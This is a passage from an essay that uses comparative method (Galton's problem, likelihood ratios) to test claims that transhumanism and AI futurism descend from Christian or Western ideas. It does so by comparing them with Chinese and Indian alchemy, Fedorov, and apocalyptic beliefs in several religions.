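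Treating a tradition as uniform is also a mistake. Freiberger criticises earlier scholars who picked out a few items, declared them representative of a whole religion, and ignored its internal conflicts and changes over time. He likens choosing a scale of comparison to choosing a map, and says that comparing a place on a map of Arizona with a room on the floor plan of a New York museum would need explaining. Comparing Kurzweil with "Buddhism" has the same fault, because Kurzweil is one inventor and Buddhists have disagreed with one another for more than two thousand years.

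Careful comparison can make a tradition look less uniform. Freiberger compared ancient Brahmanical texts about ascetics with sayings of the Christian desert monks of Egypt. The monks often praised staying in one place, which helped him notice a few Indian passages that also praise it, although nearly all the others recommend wandering.

### Galton's problem

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples. Over thirty named parents after their children, so that a man might be known as "father of Mary". Among 22 of these, the husband also lived with his wife's family, whereas about 11 would be expected by chance. Tylor thought such patterns would reveal causes common to all humanity.

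The statistician Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present these results, objected that some of the peoples might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from common ancestors. If ten of the 22 had the same ancestors, they might amount to only one case. This is now known as Galton's problem. (Galton also coined the word "eugenics", so anyone who rejects all ideas with eugenicists in their ancestry has to do without this one.)

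The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) quotes a correspondent's extreme example, in which someone who sampled all the countries of Europe and Africa would find many strong statistical patterns but would in practice have only two independent cases.

Researchers still often overlook the problem. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited studies, half on economic development and half on cultural values. Only 42 per cent of the development studies and 8 per cent of the values studies contained any attempt to correct for it. Claessens and colleagues also simulated data with two causally unconnected variables. When neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other on both variables, ordinary regressions found a connection up to 77 per cent of the time. When they reanalysed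 twelve published correlations with better controls, half became compatible with no association.

Anyone who counts religions can make the same mistake. Jews, Christians, Muslims and Mormons have all taught that the dead will rise, but they did not reach this belief independently. In a smaller example from Sandmel, Philo and the rabbis both thought Noah less righteous than Abraham. Neither needed to copy the other, because both had read in Genesis that Noah was righteous "in his generations".

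How much a shared source matters depends on the claim. If students in Lagos, Seoul and Lima all fear a rogue AI because they have seen *The Terminator*, their fears are not three independent pieces of evidence that humans naturally fear intelligent machines. But they still show that the fear isn't limited to Europeans and North Americans. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) makes the related statistical point that researchers who correct for shared ancestry by default, without first working out what causes what, may introduce bias.

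### How much does a resemblance tell us about descent?

Biologists have worked for longer than critics of transhumanism on a similar question, which is when a shared trait is evidence of common ancestry. *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of sharks and dolphins, whose shared torpedo shape is weak evidence of a common ancestor because large animals that hunt in water are likely to evolve it anyway. The tailbones that humans and monkeys share are much stronger evidence, because humans have no use for them.

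Sober and Steel (2015) make this precise in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly the observation favours the first. To find how probable descent is, we multiply our prior odds of descent by this ratio.

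The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we give even odds (1 to 1) that a movement descends from Christianity, and then learn that its members expect a better world to come. If 8 of 10 Christian-derived movements have this trait, and so do 6 of 10 unrelated ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. The odds become 1.33 to 1, so the probability rises only from 50 to 57 per cent (1.33 / 2.33).

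Suppose instead that the members expect something more specific, such as a reign of peace lasting exactly a thousand years, and that this trait occurs in 50 per cent of Christian-derived movements and 5 per cent of unrelated ones. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 1 and the probability of descent rises to 91 per cent. The specific trait is less common than the broad one even among Christian-derived movements, but it is much better evidence because it is so rare elsewhere.

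Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to a stronger case if they are independent. Five independent traits, each with a ratio of 1.33, would give a combined ratio of about 4.2 and move even odds to 81 per cent. But broad religious themes are seldom independent. People who expect a last judgement usually also expect a resurrection, because the dead must be raised to be judged, so the two traits together may count for hardly more than one.

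The calculation should also include differences. Suppose that 80 per cent of Christian-derived movements and 20 per cent of unrelated ones teach that someone can forgive our sins, and that the movement we are studying has no such teaching. This absence is one quarter as likely in a Christian-derived movement as in an unrelated one (0.2 / 0.8), so a 50 per cent probability that the movement derives from Christianity falls to 20 per cent.

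Age also makes a difference. For two species that share a trait, Sober and Steel derive the ratio from a simple model of evolution as

1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−2rt)

where *p* is the probability that a species has the trait, *r* is the rate of change and *t* is the time since the supposed common ancestor. If that ancestor is very recent, the ratio is roughly 1/*p*, which is 20 for a trait with a probability of 5 per cent and only 1.67 for one with a probability of 60 per cent. As time passes, both ratios sink towards 1. Once the last factor has fallen to a tenth, the rarer trait's ratio is down to 2.9. If ideas behave in the same way, an odd resemblance to a sermon from the 1890s is better evidence of descent than an equally odd resemblance to a prophecy from ancient Judea. But ideas may not behave in the same way, because Kurzweil could have opened a book and taken an idea straight from Joachim.

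There are other reasons not to take the numbers too seriously. A movement can have several sources, taking one idea from Christians and another from socialists. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who began at 10 per cent would reach only 53 per cent after seeing the specific trait. The method has critics even in biology, where Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin reconsidered*, argues that inferring common ancestry from similarity has serious limitations and that Darwin did not reason that way.

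Whatever the exact numbers, distinctive details are better evidence of descent than broad themes, and the best are details nobody would have had a reason to invent twice. Teachers detect copying in the same way, from shared mistakes more than from shared right answers. A detail in Kurzweil's epochs that served no purpose there and unmistakably came from Joachim would be strong evidence that transhumanism descends in part from Joachim's ideas.

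### "It refuses to accept death"

The common objection that transhumanism "refuses to accept" death names no culture, but it is too vague to pass the first step. "Refuses to accept" could refer to a wish, a belief or a way of spending money. A more definite version is that people with this view treat death as an evil, expect to escape it for good, and try to escape it without good evidence that their efforts will work.

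We might look for these four features in a religion, a pre-modern technique for prolonging life, a philosophy famous for accepting death, a branch of modern medicine, and the transhumanists who pay to have their bodies frozen. These cases are too familiar for anyone to choose them without expecting particular results, so this only outlines how a proper test would go.

| | Treats death as an evil | Expects to escape it for good | Puts effort into escaping it | Has good evidence that the effort works |
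|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians who expect a bodily resurrection | Yes | Yes, after dying | Yes, through faith and worship | None that an outsider would accept |
| Chinese alchemists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stoics | No | No | No | Does not apply |
| Cancer doctors | Usually | No, they hope to postpone it | Yes | Yes, for many treatments |
| Transhumanists who pay for freezing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody has revived a frozen person |

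The table leaves out important differences. The Christians expect God to raise them, while the alchemists and transhumanists rely on human skill. Views also differ within traditions. The *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, recommends accepting death calmly.

The definite version of the objection applies to the Christians, the alchemists and the transhumanists, but not to the Stoics or the doctors. A critic who thinks it childish to hope for endless life should therefore say so to Christians as well. A Catholic critic could reply that waiting for God to give us endless life is different from trying to seize it for ourselves. This reply properly answers the fifth step because it identifies a difference, but only people who believe in God have much reason to accept it.

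Some critics may instead be worried about overcrowding, or about rich people staying in charge for centuries. These objections apply only to methods that keep people alive on Earth. They would apply to transhumanists if their methods worked, and would have applied to the alchemists if theirs had. They would also apply slightly to cancer doctors, whose work increases the cost of pensions. They would not apply to Christians who expect to rise at the end of the world, so a critic with these worries can consistently criticise transhumanists but not those Christians.

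### When unequal treatment is fair

Critics can hold two groups to the same standard of evidence and still scrutinize the more powerful one more closely. Suppose a small monastery and a company with forty billion dollars both believe, for equally poor reasons, that a machine will soon end history. The company can act on its belief in ways that affect everyone, so it owes the public more explanation and should face more scrutiny. Influence is therefore a good reason to examine the best-funded of the TESCREAL ideologies first, but not to treat all seven as a single ideology.

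A difference in coercion can also justify different verdicts. A woman who refuses medical treatment because she thinks her death is God's will is deciding about her own life, whereas a government that bans the treatment for the same reason is deciding for millions of people, some of whom believe in other gods or none. Likewise, buying a brain implant for oneself is different from requiring employees to get one.

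Scale matters mainly where harm accumulates. One family that selects embryos for height barely affects anyone else, but a whole country doing so may make life harder for short people.

A critic who relies on one of these differences has to apply it everywhere. If OpenAI's power justifies extra scrutiny, then the Chinese government, the Vatican and the Gulf monarchies deserve extra scrutiny for whatever power they have. We can test this by imagining that all the leading AI companies were in Shenzhen and California had only a few enthusiasts. If the critic's attention would not move to Shenzhen, power was not the real reason for the extra scrutiny.

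The difference also has to be relevant to the objection. Power matters to whether someone is imposing an idea on others. It doesn't affect where the idea came from or whether it is true, so a bad argument for the Singularity is equally bad whether or not the person making it is powerful.

Critics don't have to give every tradition equal attention. A San Francisco journalist who writes only about San Francisco companies may just be covering local news, which isn't hypocritical. But a journalist who has looked only at those companies can't conclude that their faults are Californian or Western, because companies in Seoul or Bangalore might have the same ones.

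## Did other traditions try to defeat death and enhance the body?

Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) opens with the Sumerian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, from about 1700 BCE. King Gilgamesh seeks immortality and learns of a herb on the seabed that could grant it. He finds the herb, but a snake steals it before he can eat any. Bostrom then mentions explorers who sought the Fountain of Youth, alchemists who tried to make the Elixir of Life, and Daoists in China who sought physical immortality. He treats them all as examples of a desire as old as our species.

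These people may not all have wanted what Ray Kurzweil wants. Chinese alchemists, Indian doctors and alchemists, and the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov wrote down their aims, so we can compare them with transhumanists more closely. We can ask what they wanted, how they meant to get it, how they thought of the body, who could benefit, and whether the state they hoped to reach was final.

### Chinese alchemy

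In *waidan* (outer alchemy), Daoist alchemists heated minerals and metals to make an elixir, which they usually swallowed. In *neidan* (inner alchemy), they tried to produce the elixir inside themselves, mainly through meditation and breathing. *Views of Time in Chinese Alchemy* (Pregadio, 2021) dates the earliest evidence of waidan to the middle of the second century BCE and of neidan to the early eighth century CE.

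Both methods came to depend on a theory of how the world began. The *Daode jing*, the text to which Daoists trace their tradition, teaches that the Dao, the formless source of everything, produces the One, the One produces the Two, the Two produce the Three, and the Three produces all things. On one common reading, the One is a state of unity, the Two are yin and yang (the passive and active principles), and the Three is what yin and yang produce when they rejoin. Time as we know it begins only at the end of this sequence. Alchemists tried to go back through the stages to a condition from before time began, a process they called "inverting the course".

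In waidan, the alchemist heated ingredients in a sealed vessel, believing this would return them to the undivided state that existed before the cosmos. In neidan, practitioners tried to return themselves to that state. They refined essence into breath, breath into spirit, and spirit into emptiness, reducing three components to two, then one, then none. Some masters added a last step, in which the practitioner returns to the ordinary world and realises that it and the Dao are the same.

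Alchemists also believed that nature takes 4,320 years to make an elixir underground. A year of 360 days, each with twelve double-hours, contains 4,320 double-hours, so they thought an alchemist could do the same work in one year by raising and lowering the fire to imitate the seasons. This resembles the transhumanist hope that technology will do quickly what evolution does slowly. But alchemists were trying to make faster what they thought nature would make anyway, while transhumanists mostly want things that nature has never made.

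A successful alchemist became a *xian*, usually translated as "immortal". In *Healing with Poisons* (2021), the historian Yan Liu prefers "transcendent", because xian had many ranks and could rise or fall according to their conduct, spiritual cultivation and social position. Ge Hong (283–343), the best-known early writer on alchemy, taught that a full dose of elixir takes you to heaven and half a dose leaves you on earth. He said many people prefer to stay on earth for a while because new arrivals in heaven have many official duties.

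Ge Hong also held that someone who has not done enough good deeds gets no benefit from the elixir, however well the alchemist has made it.

It is less clear whether alchemists expected the physical body to last. Ge Hong recommended gold and cinnabar (a red ore of mercury) because they do not decay, and wrote that drinking liquid gold turns the whole body golden. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Daoism* (2016) argues that Daoist adepts used the physical body to generate a new "person" that could not die, and that the idea of undying flesh is found mainly in popular biographies of the immortals. This describes neidan well, since its practitioners often compared their work to carrying and giving birth to an embryo, but it is harder to reconcile with what Ge Hong wrote about gold. Bostrom's phrase "physical immortality" therefore fits some Daoists much better than others.

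### Elixir poisoning

In 794 an alchemist gave Li Baozhen, a 62-year-old general, hope of transcendence. Li swallowed 20,000 of the alchemist's pellets and fell unconscious for days, until a Daoist adept purged him with lard and lacquer. The alchemist then asked Li why he had given up when he had almost transcended. Li took 3,000 more pellets and died.

*Healing with Poisons* attributes his death to the minerals in such pellets, which included mercury, arsenic and lead. Five emperors of the Tang dynasty (618–907) also took elixirs and died, and *Fluid Being*, an essay on mercury, likewise gives the number as at least five. Earlier rulers had taken different approaches to the risk:

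- Emperor Ai of the Eastern Jin began taking elixirs at 24. An overdose left him unable to understand affairs of state, and he died a year later.
- Emperor Daowu of the Northern Wei tried them on condemned criminals first. Many of the criminals died, and he took none himself.
- Emperor Wenxuan of the Northern Qi kept his in a jade box. He said he still enjoyed the pleasures of this world and would take it when he was about to die.

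Some alchemists were careful too. An emperor supplied the Daoist scholar Tao Hongjing (456–536) with gold and cinnabar. Tao sealed about 31 pounds of minerals in an earthenware crucible and heated them for ninety days. He expected a product that shone in nine colours, but got something that looked like frost. His disciples thought this was good enough, but Tao disagreed, and he gave up after seven attempts. He blamed the failures on the crowds of pilgrims on his mountain. According to an official history, the cause was poor ingredients, since a rival kingdom in the north had cut off the supply of realgar, an ore of arsenic.

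People went on taking elixirs partly because they could interpret illness, and even death, as signs that the elixirs worked. Daoists believed that a master might only seem to die, leave his clothes behind, and reappear far away under another name. In one of Tao's stories, four men make an elixir. Two take it and die, and the two who lose their nerve later learn that their friends have become transcendents. An eighth-century manual lists itching, vomiting, swollen hands and headaches as signs that the drug is working.

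The alchemists did learn to be more careful, however. In Tao's biography, "temporary death" after a dose is a sign of transcendence. A later manual, from the Tang dynasty, treats it as extremely dangerous and recommends starting with an amount half the size of a millet grain.

People who pay to have their bodies frozen have a similar problem, because a customer's death does not count as evidence against the method. But they can at least describe success as a revived person whom anyone can talk to, and they admit that it has not happened yet.

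Chinese alchemy is also relevant to the charge that transhumanism belongs to a rich and narrow class. In Tao's time realgar cost as much as gold, so an alchemist needed an emperor's support. Under the Tang it became as cheap as tiles and stones, and aristocrats and poets took up alchemy too. The richest people in China spent heavily on trying to escape death more than a thousand years before rich Californians did, which suggests that wealth explains part of what critics call Western.

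### Indian medicine and the mercury alchemists

Indian doctors treated prolonging life as a branch of medicine. Wujastyk explains in *Acts of Improvement* (2017) that Sanskrit medical writers divided their subject into eight areas. One of them, *rasāyana*, aimed to preserve health, prolong life, halt the decline of old age, restore youth and improve mental function. These aims resemble those of modern longevity clinics in San Francisco.

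The *Carakasaṃhitā*, one of the oldest of these medical works, describes tonics made from Indian gooseberries and other plants. For the most thorough treatment, the patient moves into a hut built to keep out wind and sun. According to the text, people who follow these treatments properly will live very long lives, and truthfulness, calm and kindness also bring the benefits of rasāyana. Like Ge Hong, then, Indian doctors connected long life with good conduct.

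According to AyurYog's *Ayurveda and alchemy*, the first works of Ayurveda, the classical medicine of India, date from the early centuries CE, while Sanskrit works on alchemy appeared from around the tenth century. The two began as separate disciplines, but Indian colleges now teach the medical part of alchemy as a branch of Ayurveda, and companies sell some of its preparations over the counter.

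The alchemists traced their knowledge to the god Śiva and honoured the *siddhas* ("perfected ones"), many of them legendary masters, who were said to have made their bodies indestructible. Their main ingredient was mercury, which they regarded as Śiva's seed. The *Rasārṇava*, a treatise from about the eleventh or twelfth century, tells alchemists to try their mercury on metals before taking it themselves. This was a kind of safety test, but it could not show that mercury damages the human nervous system.

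The siddhas wanted an undying body for a religious purpose, to reach liberation from the cycle of rebirth while still alive. The *Rasārṇava* ridicules teachers who promise liberation only at death, because by that standard a donkey is liberated when it dies. Wujastyk quotes a passage on mercury-aided meditation that ends with the practitioner "absorbed in the highest being" and content in the "bliss of mercury".

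Other Indians thought it was a mistake to want to go on living as a particular person. *Personal Immortality in Transhumanism and Ancient Indian Philosophy* (Buben, 2017) cites the Upanishads, a group of ancient Hindu scriptures. Buben follows a reading in which the true self has no memories, personality or other distinguishing features, and is identical with the whole of reality. People who grasp this stop caring whether they survive as individuals. Early Buddhists denied that such a self exists, but they too taught indifference to one's own death.

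Buben makes a good case that these texts conflict with the wish for personal immortality, but he is less convincing about where that wish comes from. He traces transhumanists' attachment to it to the individualism of John Locke and other Enlightenment writers, and finds it unsurprising that people of European descent then began to dream of ways to keep themselves around. Yet the first emperor of China, who died in 210 BCE, sent expeditions to find drugs that would prolong his life. Locke may have shaped how transhumanists argue for living longer, but the wish to live longer evidently doesn't depend on his ideas.

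### Nikolai Fedorov's common task

Fedorov (1829–1903), who worked for many years as a librarian in Moscow, believed that humanity's common task was to bring back to life everyone who had ever died. After his death, followers collected his writings as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*.

He thought that people owed this to their parents, because each generation takes its life from the one before and then pushes it aside. In his view, what we call progress is children congratulating themselves on surpassing their fathers. He therefore wanted scientists to learn to control the blind forces of nature that kill us, starting with drought and disease, and suggested that armies could use their explosives to make rain. Later, scientists would find the scattered particles of the dead and reassemble them, with each generation resurrecting its own parents, back to the first humans. Since the Earth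 would be too small for everybody, people would settle other planets.

Fedorov hoped that people would learn to build and renew their own bodies from simple matter, roughly as plants do, so they would no longer have to kill to eat. They would also stop having children and put that energy into resurrecting their ancestors.

Much of this resembles transhumanism, but Fedorov differed from most transhumanists in two ways. They want people to choose whether to enhance themselves, whereas he gave everyone the same duty and hoped that the tsar would lead the work. They also think mostly about present and future people, while Fedorov thought it would be a monstrous injustice to the dead if only the living became immortal.

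Whether Fedorov counts as Western depends on which charge we are testing. He is a strong counterexample to the charge that only British and American eugenicists could have arrived at the idea of remaking humanity through science. He developed his plan in Russia without them, and he wanted to resurrect everyone rather than select the fittest. But he supports the charge that transhumanism is Christianity in disguise, or at least shows how easily a Christian can get from the resurrection of the dead to a programme of scientific research. The Orthodox theologian Georges Florovsky, however, doubted that the plan was really Christian, since it left so much to human technique.

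Fedorov would have disliked being called Western. He contrasted Russian kinship and village life with the selfish individualism he saw in Western Europe. But the contrast was itself partly Western, because the Russians who had popularized it drew heavily on German philosophy.

One strand of today's AI futurism has a documented link to Russia. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, borrowed the word "cosmism" from the Russian movement that historians trace to Fedorov. A borrowed name is only modest evidence of borrowed ideas, but anyone who derives all seven TESCREAL ideologies from Anglo-American eugenics has to explain why one of them is named after a Russian movement.

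### How close are the parallels?

The table compares these groups with modern transhumanists. Italics mark the largest differences from transhumanism.

| | Aim | Means | View of the body | Who may benefit | Is the state final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daoist alchemists | To become a xian and, for many, *to reunite with the Dao* | Minerals, or meditation and breathing, *with good deeds as a condition* | A small copy of the cosmos that can return to its source | At first those who could afford minerals; inner alchemy was cheaper | No, a xian can rise or fall |
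| Rasāyana doctors | Long life, youth and a clear mind | Tonics, seclusion and *good conduct* | Something to maintain and renew | Patients with enough time and money | No, the patient still dies eventually |
| Siddha alchemists | *Liberation from rebirth*, in a living body | Mercury, yoga and worship of Śiva | Material to make indestructible | Pupils whom a teacher accepts | *Yes, liberation is permanent* |
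| Fedorov | *To raise all the dead* | Science, as *everyone's duty* | A debt to our parents, which we should repay and improve | *Everyone who has ever lived* | Mostly, since nobody dies again |
| Transhumanists | Longer life and greater abilities, as each person chooses | Drugs, genetic engineering, implants, perhaps uploading | Something to improve or even replace | In principle everyone, but probably the rich first | No, improvement has no limit |

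The rasāyana doctors are the least exotic of these examples and the closest to transhumanists in their aims. They gave their patients medicine to help them live longer and think better. Critics who object to the aim itself should object to these doctors as well.

Ge Hong's moral conditions set his pursuit of long life apart from transhumanism. A drug that slowed ageing would work regardless of the user's character, which worries many people. Ge Hong did not have to worry about this, because in his system an elixir would fail for a dishonest person. Some transhumanists talk about using technology to make people kinder, but they rarely make kindness a condition of living longer.

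Reunion with the Dao also differs from most of what transhumanists want. The alchemist was trying to return to an original state, whereas the Extropian Max More chose his surname because his goal was "always to improve, never to be static". But Buben notes that some transhumanists would welcome losing their individuality in an intelligence that fills the universe. This idea is one of Kurzweil's main themes, and a Daoist or a reader of the Upanishads might find it more familiar than More's ambitions.

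Chinese alchemists, like transhumanists, relied on technique to defeat death, which weakens one of the critics' arguments. Tirosh-Samuelson holds that transhumanists transferred the power to save from God to machines. The alchemists asked gods for help, but they never believed in a single creator who alone could grant eternal life, so they had no such power to transfer. Evidently, people can come to rely on technique against death without first being Christians and losing their faith.

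### Did the elixir travel from China to Europe?

Joseph Needham, the biochemist who led the history *Science and Civilisation in China*, thought that Chinese and European alchemy were connected, though Bostrom treats them as separate examples, as I have so far. On his account, the early alchemists who wrote in Greek mostly wanted to make gold, or something that looked like it, while the Chinese also wanted a drug against death. Alchemists writing in Arabic later had both aims, and Europeans learned alchemy from Arabic books in the twelfth century. In the thirteenth century, the English friar Roger Bacon wrote that alchemical medicines could greatly lengthen life.

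Ni (2020), in *Reimagining Daoist Alchemy, Decolonizing Transhumanism*, says that scholars have demonstrated this influence. The order of events fits, but an alchemist who noticed that gold never rusts could have thought of eating it independently. According to *Healing with Poisons*, the word "elixir" probably comes from *xērion*, a Greek word for a powder for wounds, which became *al-iksīr* in Arabic and then *elixir* in Latin. Europeans may therefore have got the word from Greek medicine and the hope of prolonging life from Chinese alchemy, both by way of Arabic.

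If Needham was right, defenders of transhumanism have less independent evidence than they think. A list of Chinese, Arab and European alchemists may contain one tradition three times, which is Galton's problem again. Critics who trace transhumanism back to the alchemists of medieval Europe would also be tracing it partly to China, and could no longer call that part of its ancestry Western.

### Immortals in Chinese science and fiction

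Chinese alchemy survived after reformers declared it a superstition, and Ni describes how its practitioners presented it as science. In the 1930s and 1940s, Chen Yingning matched the stages of becoming a xian with atoms, electrons and cells, and argued that stronger bodies would make a stronger nation. In the 1950s, the Communist state turned some of the old exercises into *qigong*, a secular system for improving public health. By the 1980s, qigong was a mass movement, and many of its followers hoped for paranormal powers as well as long lives.

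One of its defenders was Qian Xuesen, who studied at MIT and Caltech and later became the father of China's missile and space programme. In a 1996 letter, Qian predicted that people would merge completely with computers and gain senses that reached from atoms to the cosmos. "They are the immortals," he wrote, using the Daoist word *xian*. The Chinese edition of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared only in 2002, so it was not his source. He had spent years at American universities, but he believed Western science was too materialist for the job and needed rebuilding with ideas from ancient China.

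Ni mainly studies a popular genre of Chinese fantasy, *xiuzhen xiaoshuo* or "immortality cultivation fiction", whose heroes use Daoist alchemy to gain powers and escape death. Ni concentrates on *Immortality Cultivation 40K*, a novel of ten million characters that Sun Junjie published online in instalments between 2015 and 2018. The novel is set in a distant future where alchemists work as scientists and engineers. They attend cultivation schools that resemble research universities, then join sects that resemble corporations. Magical energy comes from stones that are also used as money.

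Cultivators advance through seven stages. At the fourth, they give birth to a spirit self that can live outside the body and generate its own virtual reality. Ni compares this spirit self to an uploaded mind. At the seventh, they dissolve into the Dao. In the Imperium, the empire that dominates the novel, these stages are also social ranks. Most people never get past the third, those at the fourth are entrepreneurs, and the few at the fifth and sixth run the government and the largest companies. People who cannot cultivate work for everyone else.

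The Federation, a group of rebel planets, opens its schools to everyone and requires successful cultivators to look after the weak. It has been fighting demons, but when it discovers that they are mutated humans seeking asylum, it invites them to join. It then allies with artificial intelligences and declares war on the Imperium.

Ni reads the Imperium as global capitalism and the Federation as an attempt to imagine human enhancement without an inferior class or race. Ni accepts much of Syed Mustafa Ali's argument that Western transhumanism expresses white anxiety. But Ni concludes that other peoples have their own transhumanist stories, and that China has produced an alternative in a "non-Christian, non-Western context".

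The first half of that description is well supported, since the novel's stages, its energy and its idea of immortality all come from Daoist alchemy, and the plot does not depend on a creator or a saviour. "Non-Western" is more doubtful. Ni reports that the genre began when Chinese fans of *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter* replaced the magic in those books with their own. The novel takes its setting from *Warhammer 40,000*, a British tabletop game, and its televised fights to the death from the American *Hunger Games* books. Ni also compares the Federation's cultivator with the ideal citizen of James Hughes, who wants governments to make enhancement safe and available to all. If the resemblance is as close as Ni suggests, Western transhumanists already had an alternative of this kind.

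The novel shows that a Chinese writer could imagine transhumanism in Daoist terms and that a large audience enjoyed reading about it, but readers can enjoy a story about immortals without wanting to become immortals themselves. Qian is better evidence that a non-Christian transhumanism exists, because he meant what he said as a forecast.

### Bostrom's history

After its first page, Bostrom's history is nearly all about Europe and the United States. He moves from the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola to Francis Bacon, Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and Darwin, then to Haldane, Bernal and Julian Huxley, and then to California. He gives the Daoists part of one sentence and leaves India out of the ancient quests. He says transhumanism has roots in "rational humanism", by which he means the Enlightenment's reliance on science and critical reason.

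Bostrom's article supports much of the critics' case. It presents the wish to exceed our limits as universal, and the transhumanist movement as a product of the European Enlightenment. These claims are compatible, but only the opening paragraph helps a defender of transhumanism, and it gives no evidence that any modern transhumanist learned anything from Gilgamesh or the Daoists. The article's details also need checking, since Bostrom attributes Huxley's statement naming transhumanism to a 1927 book, while Buben cites the same words from the 1957 essay.

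Ni has a different complaint about Bostrom, who treats magical medicine and spiritual disciplines as early attempts at something that science now does better. Ni replies that governments and reformers suppressed magic, often brutally and never with complete success, so science did not simply replace it.

This is a fair correction to the history. Four successive Chinese governments campaigned against superstition, and by the end millions of people were practising qigong. But "science has replaced magic" can mean that people have given magic up, which is false, or that science is better at keeping them alive, which is true. The survival of alchemy is not evidence of whether it works. Qian thought that the old techniques could bring out paranormal abilities, and he urged the government to fund research on them. Experiments should settle whether he was right, and the way reformers treated the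 alchemists has no bearing on the result.

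## Did other traditions foresee a last age, creations beyond control, or duties to distant descendants?

Living longer is only one part of AI futurism. Many AI futurists also believe that history is close to a decisive turn, that people may soon build something they cannot control, or that we owe a great deal to people who will live long after us. A tradition can contain any one of these ideas without the others. For instance, Hindus tell a famous story about a deadly power that nobody could take back, but according to their scriptures the present age will not end for more than 400,000 years.

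### A last age

In the Book of Revelation, an angel chains Satan for a thousand years while Christ reigns with the martyrs. Satan is then released and defeated in a final battle, God judges the dead, and a new heaven and earth replace the old ones. Christians have never agreed on how to read this. Augustine took the thousand years to be the age of the Church. Followers of William Miller, an American farmer, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Postmillennialists think Christians will improve the world until it enters the thousand years, and that Christ will return only after those years end.

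Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds a plot of this kind in AI futurism, with six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention, and a utopia. In the AI version, the saviours are the researchers who get superintelligence to share human values. The Antichrist is often the superintelligence, which is deceptive and persuasive. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

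The template is too loose to support this. Its fifth stage covers both gods who save the world and scientists who divert an asteroid. The template also fits the chemists who correctly warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, because their case included a prophecy, a danger and, with help from governments, an intervention. It is more useful to ask whether the great change happens once or keeps recurring, whether it is near, and whether people can bring it about.

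Buddhists expect the last age to recur. In the *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, an early discourse in Pali, a king fails to help the poor, poverty leads to theft and theft to killing, and human lifespans shrink from 80,000 years to ten. For seven days people mistake one another for animals and kill one another with swords. A few hide in forests and caves, then come out and agree to stop killing. Better conduct lengthens lifespans again, but only over an immense time, and when they are back to 80,000 years the next Buddha, Maitreya, appears.

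Despite that timetable, some people expected Maitreya soon. In 1351 rebels in China announced that he was about to descend, and their uprising helped end Mongol rule. Thelot notes that most of the 200-odd dates on Wikipedia's list of predicted apocalypses come from Abrahamic religions, but English-language Wikipedia's editors may know those religions best.

The Hindu counterpart is Kalki, a future incarnation of the god Vishnu. In the *Vishnu Purana*, he destroys the wicked at the end of the Kali age, the worst of four ages. The survivors' minds become as clear as crystal, and the best age begins again. By traditional reckoning, the Kali age began in 3102 BCE and lasts 432,000 years, so about 427,000 years remain.

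Many Muslims expect the Mahdi, the "guided one", to fill the earth with justice before the Last Judgement. The Quran does not mention him, and the belief rests on *hadith*, reports of what Muhammad said and did. In Shia tradition, anyone who fixes a date for his coming is a liar. Muhammad Ahmad declared himself the Mahdi in Sudan in 1881 and took Khartoum four years later.

Zoroastrians, whose religion began among ancient Iranians, expect *frashokereti*, the "making wonderful" of the world. In the *Bundahishn*, a compilation from around the ninth century CE that preserves older material, a saviour raises the dead. Everyone then walks through molten metal, which feels like warm milk to the righteous. Evil permanently loses its power, and people become immortal. Humans help bring this about, and in one of the oldest hymns Zarathustra asks that he and his followers be among those who make the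 world wonderful.

| | Once or recurring? | Near? | Can people bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian millennialists | Once | Many have thought so | Only postmillennialists think Christians can help much |
| Buddhists awaiting Maitreya | Recurring | Not in the scriptures, but rebels have said so | Partly, by behaving better |
| Hindus awaiting Kalki | Recurring | No | No |
| Muslims awaiting the Mahdi | Once | Opinions vary | God decides, though some try to prepare the way |
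| Zoroastrians | Once | Not usually | Yes, by helping good against evil |
| AI futurists | Once | Often within decades or less | Yes, and they could decide not to |

The Singularity resembles the Christian, Muslim and Zoroastrian last ages more than the Hindu and Buddhist ones, which gives some support to critics who see an Abrahamic pattern in it. But Zoroastrianism is not an Abrahamic religion. Historians have long suspected that Jews took some of their ideas about resurrection and the last days from Persia, though the late date of the *Bundahishn* makes this hard to prove. If they did, the Christian, Muslim and Zoroastrian last ages are not fully independent examples, and the pattern that critics call Judeo-Christian is partly Iranian in origin.

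AI futurists also differ from all five religions. They think that people alone will cause the change, and those who work on AI safety want to prevent or delay some versions of it. Christians and Muslims do not believe that people can prevent the Last Judgement.

### Powers and creations that escape

The demon Bhasmasura is the best-known Indian example of a power that turns on its giver. Tagare (1950), in *The Bhagavata Purana*, translates a version in which his name is Vrika. A sage tells Vrika that Shiva is quick to reward worshippers. Vrika cuts flesh from his body and burns it as an offering, and on the seventh day he starts to cut off his head. Shiva stops him and offers whatever he wants. Vrika asks for the power to kill anyone whose head he touches. Shiva is dismayed for a moment, but he laughs and agrees, which the storyteller compares to giving nectar to a snake.

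Vrika wants Shiva's wife and decides to test the gift on Shiva. The demon chases him across earth and heaven. The other gods cannot think of a way to counter the power, so they keep quiet. Finally Vishnu appears as a young student and remarks that Vrika looks tired. He says that nobody believes Shiva these days, and that Vrika could easily check by touching his own head, so Vrika touches it and dies.

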